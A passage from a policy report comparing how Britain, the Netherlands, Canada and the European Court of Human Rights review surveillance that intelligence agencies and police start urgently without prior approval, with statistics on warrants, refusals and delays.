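The FBI had not kept its exigent letters, but the phone companies had, so the inspector general subpoenaed copies. The companies had reason to keep count, because they wanted legal cover for handing over their customers' records. The inspectors who investigated simulators had no such source, because a simulator communicates with phones directly and no company holds a list of uses to compare with the court's files. Auditors would have the same problem with police who run live facial recognition on their own cameras, unless the system keeps a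 log that the police cannot switch off or edit.

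## Urgent interception and hacking warrants in Britain

British law makes it hard for an agency to hide surveillance it starts in an emergency. Whoever issues an urgent warrant to tap a phone or hack a computer must inform a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, who has three working days to approve or refuse it. Britain also publishes how many urgent warrants its agencies get each year, which the United States does not do for emergency wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases.

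### The ordinary double lock

Under the double lock, a minister first decides whether an interception warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews that decision, using the same application.

Under the government's *Interception of communications code of practice*, commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to check whether an official's decision was lawful and reasonable, rather than deciding the case afresh. They must take enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties, and can demand more information. A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight office IPCO, to decide.

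Hacking warrants, which the Act calls equipment interference warrants, let officers get into a computer remotely or secretly copy a phone. Intelligence agencies need a minister's decision for these too, but in police forces a chief officer makes the first decision and a commissioner approves it. In an urgent police case, therefore, the hacking begins before anyone outside law enforcement has agreed to it.

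### Starting with one approval

The code treats a case as urgent if it would not be reasonably practicable to get a commissioner's approval in the time available. Urgent warrants should involve an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, or a brief opportunity to gather intelligence.

The second ground is broad. In one of the code's examples, a suspected arms dealer books a two-day trip to Britain at short notice. The visit starts in 24 hours, and the agency requests an urgent warrant to learn who the dealer's British associates are. Nobody is in immediate danger. A day might be long enough for a minister and a commissioner both to read an application, and the code does not explain why it would not be.

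If the minister cannot sign an urgent interception warrant, a senior official may do so, but the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the warrant to state that the minister personally and expressly authorised it. The commissioner then reviews the decision using a written record of any oral briefing, including, where relevant, notes made at the time and questions the minister raised. This is a fuller record than Australia requires.

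An urgent warrant lasts five working days after the day of issue. To continue, the agency needs a renewal, which again requires two approvals and lasts six months. The commissioner may consider the original decision and the renewal together. Because a renewal application should assess how valuable the interception has been so far, the commissioner then learns what the first days produced while deciding whether the original warrant was justified. This creates a risk of hindsight bias that prior authorisation avoids.

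Commissioners review necessity and proportionality, but the code does not list urgency among the conclusions they must review. Section 24 of the Act requires only that the person who issued the warrant "considered that there was an urgent need". A commissioner might still question a doubtful claim of urgency.

In March 2020, the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* (2020) also extended the deadline from three working days to nine, because the pandemic had caused a shortage of commissioners. For the next year, an urgent warrant issued on a Friday evening could run for almost two weeks without an independent decision.

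### What a commissioner can do after refusing

After a refusal, the agency must stop as soon as reasonably practicable. Unlike in an ordinary case, the minister cannot ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to overturn the refusal. For interception warrants, section 24 of the Act provides that a refused warrant ends "unless already cancelled". This implies that commissioners must rule even on warrants that have already ended, so an agency cannot avoid review by finishing early.

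The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the commissioner authorise further interference to stop a hack, because stopping it can require more hacking, for instance to remove software from a suspect's phone.

Under section 25, the commissioner may also order the material destroyed or restrict how the agency uses or keeps it, but does not have to do either. The commissioner must consider any arguments from the agency and from whoever issued the warrant. Either can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review the decision on the material. The person under surveillance has no equivalent right, and section 25 does not require anyone to tell that person about the refusal.

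This discretion has advantages over the AI Act's automatic deletion. If an intercepted call revealed where a kidnapper was holding someone, a commissioner could refuse the warrant on other grounds and still let police use the recording. But an agency could also lose its warrant and keep everything it had collected. Section 25 does not cover leads that officers have already followed.

### Few refusals, and no separate count for urgent warrants

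The figures for 2024 come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025):

| Power | Authorised | Urgent | Urgent share | Refused by a commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 | 9% | 1 |
| Hacking | 3,028 | 565 | 19% | 8 |
| Bugging of homes and private vehicles by law enforcement | 203 | 9 | 4% | 0 |

IPCO does not explain why hacking warrants are urgent twice as often as interception warrants. Police may need hacking more often to find people in danger. It may also be easier to get a quick decision from a chief officer than from a minister.

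Commissioners refused thirteen applications across all powers, including the nine in the table. Of the other four, one concerned a large personal dataset and three were requests to keep legally privileged material. IPCO does not say how many of the refused warrants were urgent, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact approval rate for urgent warrants. But even if all nine refused interception and hacking warrants were urgent, commissioners would still have approved about 99 percent of the urgent ones.

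IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2022* (2024) records that Judicial Commissioners refused none of the 4,574 interception warrants they considered in 2022, so they cannot have refused an urgent one. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, denied that so few refusals showed weak oversight. He argued that agencies had learned how carefully commissioners read applications and prepared their applications accordingly, and that commissioners normally ask for more information before refusing.

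In 2024 commissioners received more than 7,000 applications and asked for clarification 93 times, or roughly once in every eighty applications. They then approved most of the applications they had queried. In 2022 they asked for clarification 88 times, and agencies withdrew seven applications because of their questions. If an agency abandoned an urgent warrant after such questions, it might already have several days of recordings.

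One in eighty is a low rate. IPCO's own staff, who decide on police requests for phone records, sent back about 9 percent of those requests for more work in 2024. Part of the difference may be that ministers' officials and lawyers examine interception applications before a commissioner sees them, but police hacking warrants do not go through that step.

The urgent share of interception warrants does not seem to have grown since commissioners gained their veto. In 2017, under the older law, 341 of 3,535 warrants were urgent, or about 10 percent. No interception warrant needed a commissioner's approval then, so agencies could not use urgency to avoid it. The double lock gave them a reason to do so from 2018, yet the urgent share in 2024 was slightly lower than in 2017. Two years cannot establish a trend, but there is no sign in these figures that agencies have used the urgent route to avoid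 prior authorisation.

### Priority 2: urgency without skipping approval

Urgency became inflated in Britain's system for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Officers grade the urgency of their own requests. Public authorities handle Priority 1 requests, the most urgent, themselves. IPCO's staff handle the rest and aim to process Priority 2 requests within six hours, Priority 3 by the end of the next working day and Priority 4 by the end of the sixth working day. Officers who use Priority 2 therefore get a faster decision, but they still need IPCO's approval before they get any data.

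Priority 2's share of requests more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, in some cases in breach of the official code. The misuse delayed routine requests. IPCO raised it with the authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the share fell to 18 percent by November. Priority 2 authorisations fell from about 6,300 in April to 4,700 in November, although total authorisations rose. Priority 3's share grew by nearly five percentage points over the same months, so many of the regraded requests may have been fairly pressing.

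Some officers overstated the urgency of data requests, though this gained them only a faster answer. An urgent warrant offers more, because surveillance can start before a commissioner has seen the application, but a minister or chief officer has to take responsibility for it. An officer risks nothing by grading a data request as urgent, which may be why officers inflated those grades but apparently did not overstate urgency for interception.

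IPCO could correct the problem because it received every Priority 2 request. It does not receive every Priority 1 request, and its monthly figures leave them out, so readers cannot tell from those figures whether some officers switched to that grade. Public authorities reported 345,567 authorisations for communications data in 2024, while IPCO's system recorded 291,345. The difference of about 54,000 includes national security requests and urgent ones that authorities approved themselves. IPCO does not break down this difference and warns that the two totals are not directly comparable.

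### Inspections and error reports

A commissioner decides whether a warrant is justified, while IPCO's inspectors check how agencies carry out warrants and what they do with the material. They made 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and law enforcement agencies, 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, and four of the departments that handle ministers' warrants. Agencies must also report their own errors.

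In one case, MI5 failed to remove access to a covert camera after its authorisation had ended. When MI5 reviewed its procedures, it found ten more cases in which cameras had kept taking pictures after the authorised period or staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation. These were not urgent interception cases, but an agency that must stop surveillance after a refusal also has to be able to switch its equipment off.

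Late in 2022, the tax authority HMRC discovered that the computer system that law enforcement agencies use for intercepted material could not delete some of the data. Other agencies had the same problem. An order to destroy recordings, like an order to delete facial recognition matches, works only if the software can carry it out. In July 2024 the Home Office dropped its plan for a central replacement and left agencies to develop their own. IPCO called the lack of a coherent plan unacceptable.

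The National Crime Agency reported 47 interception errors in 2024, up from 18 the year before, mainly in how staff handled intercepted material. IPCO blamed poor training and failure to follow guidance, among other causes, and saw no sign of improvement by the end of the year. Part of the rise reflects better detection, because the agency's own investigations had uncovered old mistakes. The agency's errors matter for urgent warrants because, according to IPCO, almost all of those in 2017 were for MI5 or the National Crime Agency.

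Error reports can also reveal surveillance that no one authorised. Of the 1,730 reportable errors with communications data in 2024, 294 involved data obtained without authority under the Act.

Most error reports come from the agencies themselves, so the system depends on their honesty. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (July 2026) announced that an inquiry had found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct in a case where the High Court and a tribunal had received false evidence. The case concerned an informant, not a warrant, but commissioners also rely on MI5's account of the facts when they review its urgent warrants.

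IPCO can demand documents. In July 2024 the then Foreign Secretary refused to show it papers cited in applications for overseas operations, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson made a formal demand, and the next Foreign Secretary released the papers in September.

Since 2024 IPCO has also had a framework for inspecting AI tools, including those that agencies use to prepare applications or analyse the data they collect. Under an urgent warrant, an agency could run such tools on several days of data before a commissioner reads the application.

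### Less money for oversight

IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4 percent below its 2024/25 allocation but almost the same as its spending that year. In October 2024, to save money, it cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days each to 80, which reduced the available time by 23 percent, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO maintains that this does not affect its service on authorisations. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024.

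IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough, or lengthen its response times for communications data. The law fixes the deadline for reviewing urgent warrants, so inspections are easier to reduce. Cutting them would make it harder to find unauthorised surveillance and data that agencies should have deleted.

As under the AI Act, slower prior authorisation would make more cases count as urgent, even if the threats agencies face stayed the same.

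## The Dutch review committee that rules on urgency itself

In the Netherlands, a three-person committee reviews the intelligence services' use of their most intrusive powers. When a service has used the emergency route, the committee rules separately on whether the case was urgent. British law does not clearly require the commissioners who review urgent warrants to decide that question.

The committee is the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), roughly "review committee for the use of powers". Two members have long experience in the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. The TIB oversees the civilian service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD). The powers it reviews include tapping phones, hacking computers, intercepting internet cables, hiding cameras and microphones in private rooms, and searching homes.

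Ordinarily, the interior minister first gives permission to the AIVD, or the defence minister to the MIVD. The TIB then checks that the surveillance is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, that no milder method would do, and that the request meets the formal requirements. If it finds the permission unlawful, the permission lapses and the service may not start the surveillance. Permission usually lasts three months, and the TIB reviews every renewal. According to its annual report for 2025, the TIB handles nearly 100 requests a week, about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's permission.

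### A seven-day test of urgency

Article 37 of the *Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017* sets out the emergency route. When a service cannot wait for the ordinary procedure, the minister gives permission orally and the service starts at once. The service must then put the request in writing without delay ("onverwijld"), first for the minister and afterwards for the TIB, but the Act sets no number of days.

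The TIB treats a case as urgent if, when the service learns of the situation, it can expect to have to use the power within seven days. A case would qualify, for example, if the AIVD learned on a Monday that a suspected spy would meet a contact in a hotel that Friday. But if the AIVD had known for three weeks and asked the minister for permission only the night before, the TIB would in principle find the emergency route unlawful, even though nobody could have completed the ordinary procedure overnight.

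Seven days is lenient compared with the EU AI Act's test of urgency, but the period is fixed, whereas the Act's test allows more time when the reviewing body is slow or closed at weekends. The TIB needs only two dates to apply the seven-day period, though the service usually supplies both.

*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), a letter from the interior minister to parliament, describes what happens when the TIB rules against the service. If the TIB finds the permission itself unlawful, the service must immediately destroy everything it collected. If the surveillance was lawful but the use of the emergency route was not, the TIB decides what happens to the data from before its ruling and may order the service to destroy it.

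The table keeps the two kinds of ruling apart. The last column covers all requests, whether or not the service used the emergency route.

| Year | Requests reviewed | Emergency requests | Emergency share | Emergency route wrongly used | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,383 | 193 | 5.7% | 7 | 148 (4.4%) |
| 2024 | 4,445 | 199 | 4.8% (4.5% by the counts) | 14 | 159 (3.6%) |
| 2025 | 4,615 | about 134 | 2.9% | 4 | 206 (4.5%) |

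The TIB's annual report for 2024 gives 199 emergency requests, or 4.5 percent of the total. The next annual report puts the 2024 share at 4.8 percent and does not explain the change. The 2025 count in the table is calculated from the percentage for that year.

The TIB does not publish how many emergency requests it refused because the surveillance itself was unlawful. The minister says the rate is not significantly different from the rate for ordinary requests. If it was the same in 2024, the services would have had to destroy the results of about seven emergency operations that year.

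### What a wrong use of the emergency route costs

In all four 2025 cases, the TIB recorded that the service had used the emergency route unlawfully but attached no further consequence. A service that skips prior authorisation without good reason can therefore usually keep what it collected, as long as the surveillance would have been lawful anyway. The TIB's leniency is understandable, because destroying the data would deprive the service of intelligence it could have obtained lawfully a week or two later. But as a result, the ruling on urgency puts little direct pressure on the services.

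At least once, the TIB has ruled an emergency start unlawful because the AIVD's reasons for urgency did not fit what the TIB already knew about the case. In 2024 the TIB found a legal defect in an AIVD request and asked questions, and the AIVD withdrew the request. The AIVD later resubmitted it through the emergency route. After the ruling, it had to destroy what it had collected.

A duty judge who had never seen the first request would probably have missed this. The TIB also works from the agency's own file, but it can compare a new file with old ones because it sees every request from two services and sees long operations again every three months.

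### More than ten days to write a request

In early July 2024 the TIB wrote to the interior minister together with the CTIVD, a separate supervisor that checks how the services use their powers during and after an operation. The CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems, and the services' staff must answer its questions. The two supervisors had found that in 58 percent of emergency cases over the previous six months, the AIVD had taken more than ten calendar days to put the minister's oral permission in writing.

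The TIB can begin its review only after it receives the written request. If the AIVD started an operation on 1 March and the request reached the TIB on 12 March, an ordinary week of review would end on 19 March. The operation would have run for 18 days before anybody independent had ruled on it. Under American foreign intelligence law, it would have had to stop after seven. The CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), explains that each extra day makes it harder for the service to destroy everything if the TIB refuses. By then, analysts may well have copied parts of the data into reports and other files.

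The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties replied on 1 September 2025, fourteen months later. The minister agreed that the AIVD must submit requests without delay, but objected that the supervisors' ten days were not a legal limit. The minister argued that the team requesting emergency surveillance also runs it, so it cannot write the request at the same time. It also has to write carefully, because a refusal would mean destroying the results. In the most recent half-year, 40 percent of cases had taken more than ten calendar days, but only 9 percent had taken more than ten working days. The minister also said there had been no case in which the AIVD could not destroy data after a refusal. The minister declined to set a fixed deadline, arguing that one long enough for every situation would be almost meaningless.

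These are largely the AIVD's own arguments, which also appear in its internal note *Kamerbrief onverwijlde spoed ex artikel 37 WIV 2017* (2025), advising the minister to sign the letter. The fall from 58 to 40 percent is progress, but the 9 percent figure looks better only because ten working days are two calendar weeks. The argument about staff explains a delay of a few days better than one of two weeks, since a colleague outside the operation could help with the drafting. Australia, Britain and the United States all have fixed deadlines of some kind, although their emergencies vary just as much.

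The TIB deals with most ordinary requests within a week, so in many emergency cases the AIVD took longer to write the request than the committee would have taken to review it. Having the committee on call day and night would not solve that problem, but a shorter first request might. The services and the TIB have discussed simplifying the paperwork.

### Why emergency use fell

Emergency requests fell by about a third in 2025, while total requests rose by almost 4 percent. The drop in the emergency share in 2024 means much less, because the number of emergency requests rose slightly that year while the total grew by 31 percent.

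The supervisors' letter may have contributed to the drop in 2025. It demanded faster submission rather than fewer emergencies, but a service that knows it must write the request promptly gains less from starting before approval. The TIB's 14 adverse rulings in 2024, including the one that led to destruction, may also have made the services more careful about what they called urgent. The timing fits both explanations, but the annual report for 2025 gives no cause, and fewer sudden threats that year would produce the same figures.

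The number of wrong uses is even weaker evidence. It fell from 14 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, or from 7 percent of emergency requests to 3 percent, but the rate was 3.6 percent in 2023, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 2024 and 2025 more than one time in ten.

These figures exclude any operation that started on oral permission and never reached the TIB in writing. The TIB could not refuse such an operation, though the minister would know of it and the CTIVD could find it in the AIVD's systems.

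### Refusals that the services can repair

In 2025 the TIB refused 206 requests, 4.5 percent of the total across both routes. The services changed and resubmitted nearly 70 percent of these, often with a narrower target, and the TIB then approved them. The services either did not resubmit the other 60, 1.3 percent of the total, or had them refused more than once. The final approval rate of almost 99 percent is close to the rate for Utah's judges.

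More than half of the refusals were at least partly about proportionality. Many involved "non-targets", people or companies who pose no threat themselves but may lead to somebody who does. The TIB accepts such surveillance in some circumstances, though not on the scale the services wanted. Other refusals were avoidable because the request had left something out, such as a safeguard, another user of the device or the results of earlier surveillance. This happened in more than a quarter of the AIVD's cases and about 15 percent of the MIVD's. The TIB links this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

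A careless omission matters more in an emergency. In the ordinary procedure, the service corrects the request and starts a little later. After an emergency start, if the TIB refuses the request for the same omission, the service must destroy everything it has collected, even if the TIB would approve a corrected request for the future. This gives the AIVD a strong reason to get the paperwork right, which helps explain why it takes so long to write. That time also lets the drafters see what the surveillance has found before they explain why it was necessary.

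### The Temporary Act

Since 1 July 2024, the Netherlands has also had a form of late review that does not depend on urgency. In investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme, mainly Russia and China, the Temporary Act replaced the TIB's prior approval of some steps with binding supervision by the CTIVD during and after use. The services had argued that the 2017 Act was too slow for tracking hackers who keep changing their methods and servers. The Temporary Act lapses on 1 July 2028.

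Before a hack, a service may scout computer systems with permission from its own head rather than the TIB. Once the TIB has approved a tap or a hack, the service can add new identifiers for the same target, such as another phone number, without a new request. The head of the service must notify the CTIVD, which can order the service to stop, delete the data, or both.

After-the-fact authorisation requires the service to submit a request after an emergency start and the TIB to rule on it. Under the Temporary Act, the service can instead carry on unless the CTIVD steps in, so an understaffed supervisor has the same effect as one that approves everything.

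The CTIVD lacked staff when the Act took effect. The government had promised it ten more posts in 2022, but the CTIVD had no room for them until it moved into a second temporary office in April 2025. It could not carry out all its binding supervision until October 2025. The services did not exploit this gap, and left several of the new powers unused or tried them only in a few pilot cases. The TIB would review requests under the Act only if the CTIVD was able to supervise what followed.

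The Act loosened the rules, but it also gave a legal basis to the TIB's prior review of the real-time collection of data on who is communicating with whom and where. The TIB had previously reviewed this collection under an agreement with the services.

### An evaluation with little to evaluate

Ministers Rijkaart and Brekelmans published the first evaluation of the Act, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, in December 2025. The services carried it out themselves and assessed the Act's effects by interviewing their own staff. They reported that cable interception under the Act had given them a better view of hostile states, and that adding identifiers to a running operation had made them more effective. They complained that in a few cases the TIB had taken more than four weeks to rule. The ministers were optimistic about the Act but conceded that nobody could yet say whether it had achieved its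 aim.

When a service asks to renew an operation, it must report what the operation has produced so far. Based on these reports, TIB (2025), the committee's letter to parliament, reports no sign of the significant extra results that hacking under the Act was supposed to bring. The results of cable interception had not met the services' high expectations either. The TIB thought it was too early for a full picture.

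In early December 2025, the CTIVD reported that it had never used its power to stop an operation or order deletion. It explained that milder interventions had worked because the services knew it could go further. That may be true, but the CTIVD had been supervising the Act in full for only two months, and it would have found less to stop while its supervision was partial.

In April 2026 the ministers answered questions from the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2026). They agreed with the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA group that the services had hardly been able to use important parts of the Act. To address the complaint about slow rulings, they were considering a statutory deadline for the TIB, though the TIB saw drawbacks in this. GroenLinks-PvdA asked how they would prevent a supervisor under time pressure from ruling without enough grounds.

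The TIB blames the delays partly on another change. The Temporary Act lets ministers appeal either supervisor's rulings to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The TIB used to explain only what was wrong with a request. Now it has to set out every legal element of a refusal in case a minister appeals, a heavy burden for its 17 staff.

### The first appeal

Between July 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers appealed only one TIB ruling. The TIB had refused to let the MIVD carry out a form of non-cable bulk interception because it considered the plan disproportionate and too loosely targeted. The Council of State annulled the ruling on 9 May 2025. According to the TIB, the proceedings showed that it had been wrong about the scope of the operation the minister meant to permit and about how the data would be reduced, so the court told it to rule again on the correct facts.

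In this case, a reviewer with a technical expert among its members wrongly ruled against a service before the surveillance had begun. A reviewer in a hurry could make the same mistake about an emergency operation, and the service would then have to destroy its results. That is a good argument for a right of appeal, which the 2017 Act, including its emergency route, does not provide.

The government wants to allow appeals against all TIB rulings. In December 2025 the next interior minister argued in another letter, also called *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the TIB and the services could otherwise deadlock over what the law means. But he preferred to wait for a complete revision of the 2017 Act, which he hoped to finish before July 2028. The Temporary Act gives the right of appeal to the ministers. A person whose computer a service has hacked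 would not normally know there was a ruling to contest.

The appeal procedure has already produced one odd case, in which the TIB advised a service on how to get an operation approved. The service had asked to renew an operation that had been running for years, this time under the Temporary Act, and the TIB saw that it would have to refuse. Worried that the operation would stop during an appeal, the TIB suggested that the service file the request under the 2017 Act instead. It refused the first version and approved the second immediately. The TIB acted to protect national security, and the second version still had to pass the ordinary test, but by giving this advice the committee did more than review the request.

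In another case under the Temporary Act, the TIB refused a hacking request because the MIVD had not described the technical risks. The TIB knew from its other work that the MIVD was aware of such risks. As with the AIVD's resubmitted request in 2024, it caught the omission because it had information from outside the file.

### A neural network that the TIB had not approved

In autumn 2024 the AIVD asked the TIB to approve a search of data from bulk interception and mentioned in the request that it was using a neural network, a type of AI model. The AIVD thought this was covered by its general power to analyse data automatically, which does not need the TIB's approval. The TIB refused the request. It held that a stricter provision applied because the network worked on data from internet cables, so the AIVD should have submitted the use of the network for review.

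Like the FBI with its filter tool, the AIVD had decided for itself that it did not need approval. The TIB learned of the neural network only because the AIVD mentioned it, and would have had no reason to ask about it if the AIVD had described only the search.

The dispute later affected the Temporary Act, which has its own rules for automated analysis of bulk-intercepted data. Both supervisors disagree with the services about how broadly the stricter provision applies, and the services have held off using the new power in the meantime. In April 2026 the ministers called this worrying because it made threats harder to detect. They expected that if talks failed, the Council of State would have to decide.

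In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of how both services use AI and automated analysis, and of the risks to citizens. It will use the results to decide whether to investigate the legality of that use.

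## What courts have required of emergency surveillance

While the Dutch committee rules on urgency under Dutch law, courts in Canada and Germany and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg have decided which safeguards an emergency procedure must have to be lawful. They objected mainly to vague definitions of an emergency and weak checks afterwards. None objected to officials acting without a judge's prior approval in a real emergency.

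### A Canadian wiretap that police never had to disclose

Since 1993, section 184.4 of Canada's Criminal Code has let police intercept calls without a judge's approval when this is immediately necessary to prevent serious harm. In *R. v. Tse*, police used this power after a woman received calls from her father saying that kidnappers were holding him for ransom. About 24 hours later, they got a judge's approval to continue. The accused challenged section 184.4, and the trial judge in British Columbia found it unconstitutional. In April 2012, all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed.

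The Court accepted the emergency power itself. Police needed reasonable grounds to believe that they could not get authorisation in time, and could intercept a call only if one party was the likely offender or the victim. At trial, prosecutors had to prove that police had met these conditions. The Court set no fixed time limit, but reasoned that each passing hour makes it harder to argue that police could not have reached a judge. Police must therefore seek authorisation "with all reasonable dispatch".

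Canadian police can seek urgent authorisation under section 188 of the Criminal Code, which lets a specially designated judge authorise interception for up to 36 hours. An Ontario judge had ruled that these applications must be in writing, while police in British Columbia routinely made them orally. The Supreme Court allowed oral applications, on oath and with a record of what the officer told the judge. The trial judge had suggested that an officer could complete an application within minutes, since a corporal had explained his grounds in the witness box in less than ten minutes. The Supreme Court called this "highly unrealistic", because police must first collect the facts, brief a designated officer and find a designated judge. A duty judge with a known phone number would remove the delay in finding a judge, but not the other delays.

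Section 188 does not cover every emergency, because it exists to gather evidence and police cannot use it to prevent a crime that nobody has begun to commit. It also authorises only future interception. If police listen for six hours, free a hostage and stop, they need no judge's approval for those six hours, so Canada's emergency route does not guarantee after-the-fact authorisation.

The Court gave great weight to telling people afterwards that police had tapped their phones. Someone whose home police enter in an emergency knows at once and can complain, but someone whose phone they tap may learn of it only if a prosecution follows. The Court adopted the argument of a group of defence lawyers that notice "stands almost alone as an external safeguard" against a secret wiretap without a warrant. Parliament was free to choose another safeguard, but it had provided none. A duty to notify people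 later would not have slowed the police, so the government could not justify leaving it out.

The Court welcomed the idea of annual reports to Parliament but did not require them, because a yearly count does not review any particular wiretap. It also declined to require detailed records made at the time, reasoning that officers would be concentrating on the emergency. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because someone who receives a notice three months later can hardly challenge the claim of urgency without knowing what the officers were thinking when they acted. A recording of a section 188 application would help, if one exists.

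### Parliament's repair

The Court gave Parliament a year to fix the law. The amendments received royal assent on 27 March 2013, 17 days before the deadline, according to Public Safety Canada's *Annual report on the use of electronic surveillance 2023*. The government had proposed a notice rule in three earlier bills, none of which passed.

Kirkby and Valiquet (2013) explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-55* that the new law went beyond the judgment. The law restricted the power to police officers, where previously any "peace officer" could use it, a term that included mayors, bailiffs and prison guards. It limited emergency interception to the offences for which police can get an ordinary wiretap, although the Supreme Court had thought such a list would add little protection. It also required the federal government and the provinces to publish annual figures.

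The notice rule is now section 196.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2024). The authorities must notify the object of an interception in writing within 90 days. A judge can postpone the notice by up to three years at a time while an investigation continues. In cases of terrorism, organised crime and certain other offences, including some involving foreign interference, the judge can do so even if the investigation has ended. The section sets no maximum number of extensions.

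Parliament did not limit how long police may listen before they go to a judge. A committee witness, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, asked for a 24-hour limit. The witness cited *R. v. Riley*, an Ontario case in which police intercepted calls under section 184.4 for four days, and said that at least one detachment of the federal police already seemed to follow a 24-hour policy.

### Half the letters came back

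British Columbia publishes the most detailed figures. The table draws on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the British Columbia Ministry of Attorney General's *Annual Report on the Use of Electronic Surveillance*.

| Report | Interceptions | Investigations | People charged | Notices sent | Notices returned undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 350 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 2024 | 726 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
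| 2025 | 821 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The 2023 row includes eleven interceptions from 2022. The province appears to count each connection as an interception, including the many that had no duration, so the 821 interceptions in 2025 were not 821 separate wiretaps. One long kidnapping case can greatly change the total. The British Columbia Ministry of Attorney General's *2021 Annual Report on the Use of Electronic Surveillance* (2022) lists 2,129 interceptions from 2020 and 70 from 2021.

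Twelve of the 24 notices in the table came back undelivered, including eight of the nine in 2024. The ministry does not explain why, though police who act within hours may have only a phone number and an old address. Although the law requires the authorities to notify them, people who never received the letter are in much the same position as before *Tse*, because the safeguard that the Supreme Court relied on has failed for them.

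The figures also suggest that judges see few of these cases. British Columbia's reports for 2023 to 2025 list no section 188 authorisations, although oral applications under that section were routine in the province at the time of *Tse*. In 2024, 607 of the 726 interceptions concerned kidnapping or unlawful confinement, but none of the ordinary wiretap authorisations the province lists for that year names either offence. Most of the emergencies may have ended before police needed a judge, since the 726 interceptions lasted less than seven hours in total. But because nobody was charged, no trial judge will examine whether the emergencies were real.

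The reports also contain errors. The 2025 summary reports more than ten hours of interception for one investigation, but the calls listed for it add up to just over one hour. The published total of 22 hours is therefore about nine hours too high.

Quebec counts differently. The *Rapport annuel requis selon l'article 195 du Code criminel* (2025), from the province's prosecution service, the Directeur des poursuites criminelles et pénales, lists one emergency investigation in 2023 for each of three police forces but gives the total as one. It records no notices for that year. Police intercepted no communications in two of the three cases, and the interception in the third lasted almost nine hours. The report does not explain why it records no notice for the third case. The notice may have gone out the following year, or a judge may have postponed it.

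Public Safety Canada reports no emergency interceptions from 2019 to 2023 in the federal cases its figures cover, which include drug trafficking and terrorism. Federal investigators seem to have managed without the power for those five years, even though governments often cite such offences to justify emergency routes. On these figures, Canadian police use the power mainly for kidnappings and threats of violence, perhaps more because of the strict conditions the Court upheld than because of anything Parliament added later.

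### What the European Court wants a late reviewer to decide

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), Zakharov, a publisher, complained that mobile phone companies had to install equipment through which the security service could intercept anyone's calls. He could not prove that the service had intercepted his own calls, but the Court examined the law anyway because people under secret surveillance can rarely prove it.

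The European Court of Human Rights found Russia's emergency surveillance procedure inadequate, even though officers had to stop if a judge had not approved the surveillance within 48 hours. Officers could use the procedure when a serious offence was imminent, but also when they had information about events endangering "national, military, economic or ecological security", even without an immediate serious danger. This gave them almost unlimited discretion to decide what was urgent.

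The judge's powers were also too narrow. The judge could not rule on whether the emergency was genuine, or decide whether officers should keep or destroy what they had collected in the first 48 hours. An operation that ended after 47 hours therefore escaped effective judicial review. The EU AI Act does not expressly require a ruling on urgency either.

Other defects weakened the time limit further. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Russian judges did not check for reasonable suspicion or test whether interception was necessary and proportionate. Russian rules also prohibited the interception equipment from logging its use, so a supervisor could not discover interceptions that officers had never submitted to a judge. The security service had direct access to the networks and did not have to show the phone company an authorisation, so there was no outside record like the phone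 companies' copies of the FBI's exigent letters.

The Court expects states to notify people they have put under surveillance once this would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance. It does not require them to notify everyone, since this could expose continuing work. A state can also comply by letting anyone who suspects surveillance complain to an independent body without first proving it, as Britain does through a tribunal. Russia offered neither, so a person could normally find out only through a prosecution or a leak.

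In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two members of a Hungarian watchdog organisation challenged a law that allowed counter-terrorism police to search homes secretly and intercept communications with the justice minister's permission, without involving a judge. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that urgency did not justify excluding judges from ordinary cases, because the head of the service could already authorise surveillance alone for 72 hours in an emergency. When a non-judicial authority approves surveillance in advance, the Court normally expects a review afterwards.

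Neither ruling led to the changes it required. In *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022), the Court found another violation because Hungary's law still lacked adequate safeguards. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it found that the problems identified in *Zakharov* remained. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Court belongs.

### Approval without reasons in Bulgaria and Poland

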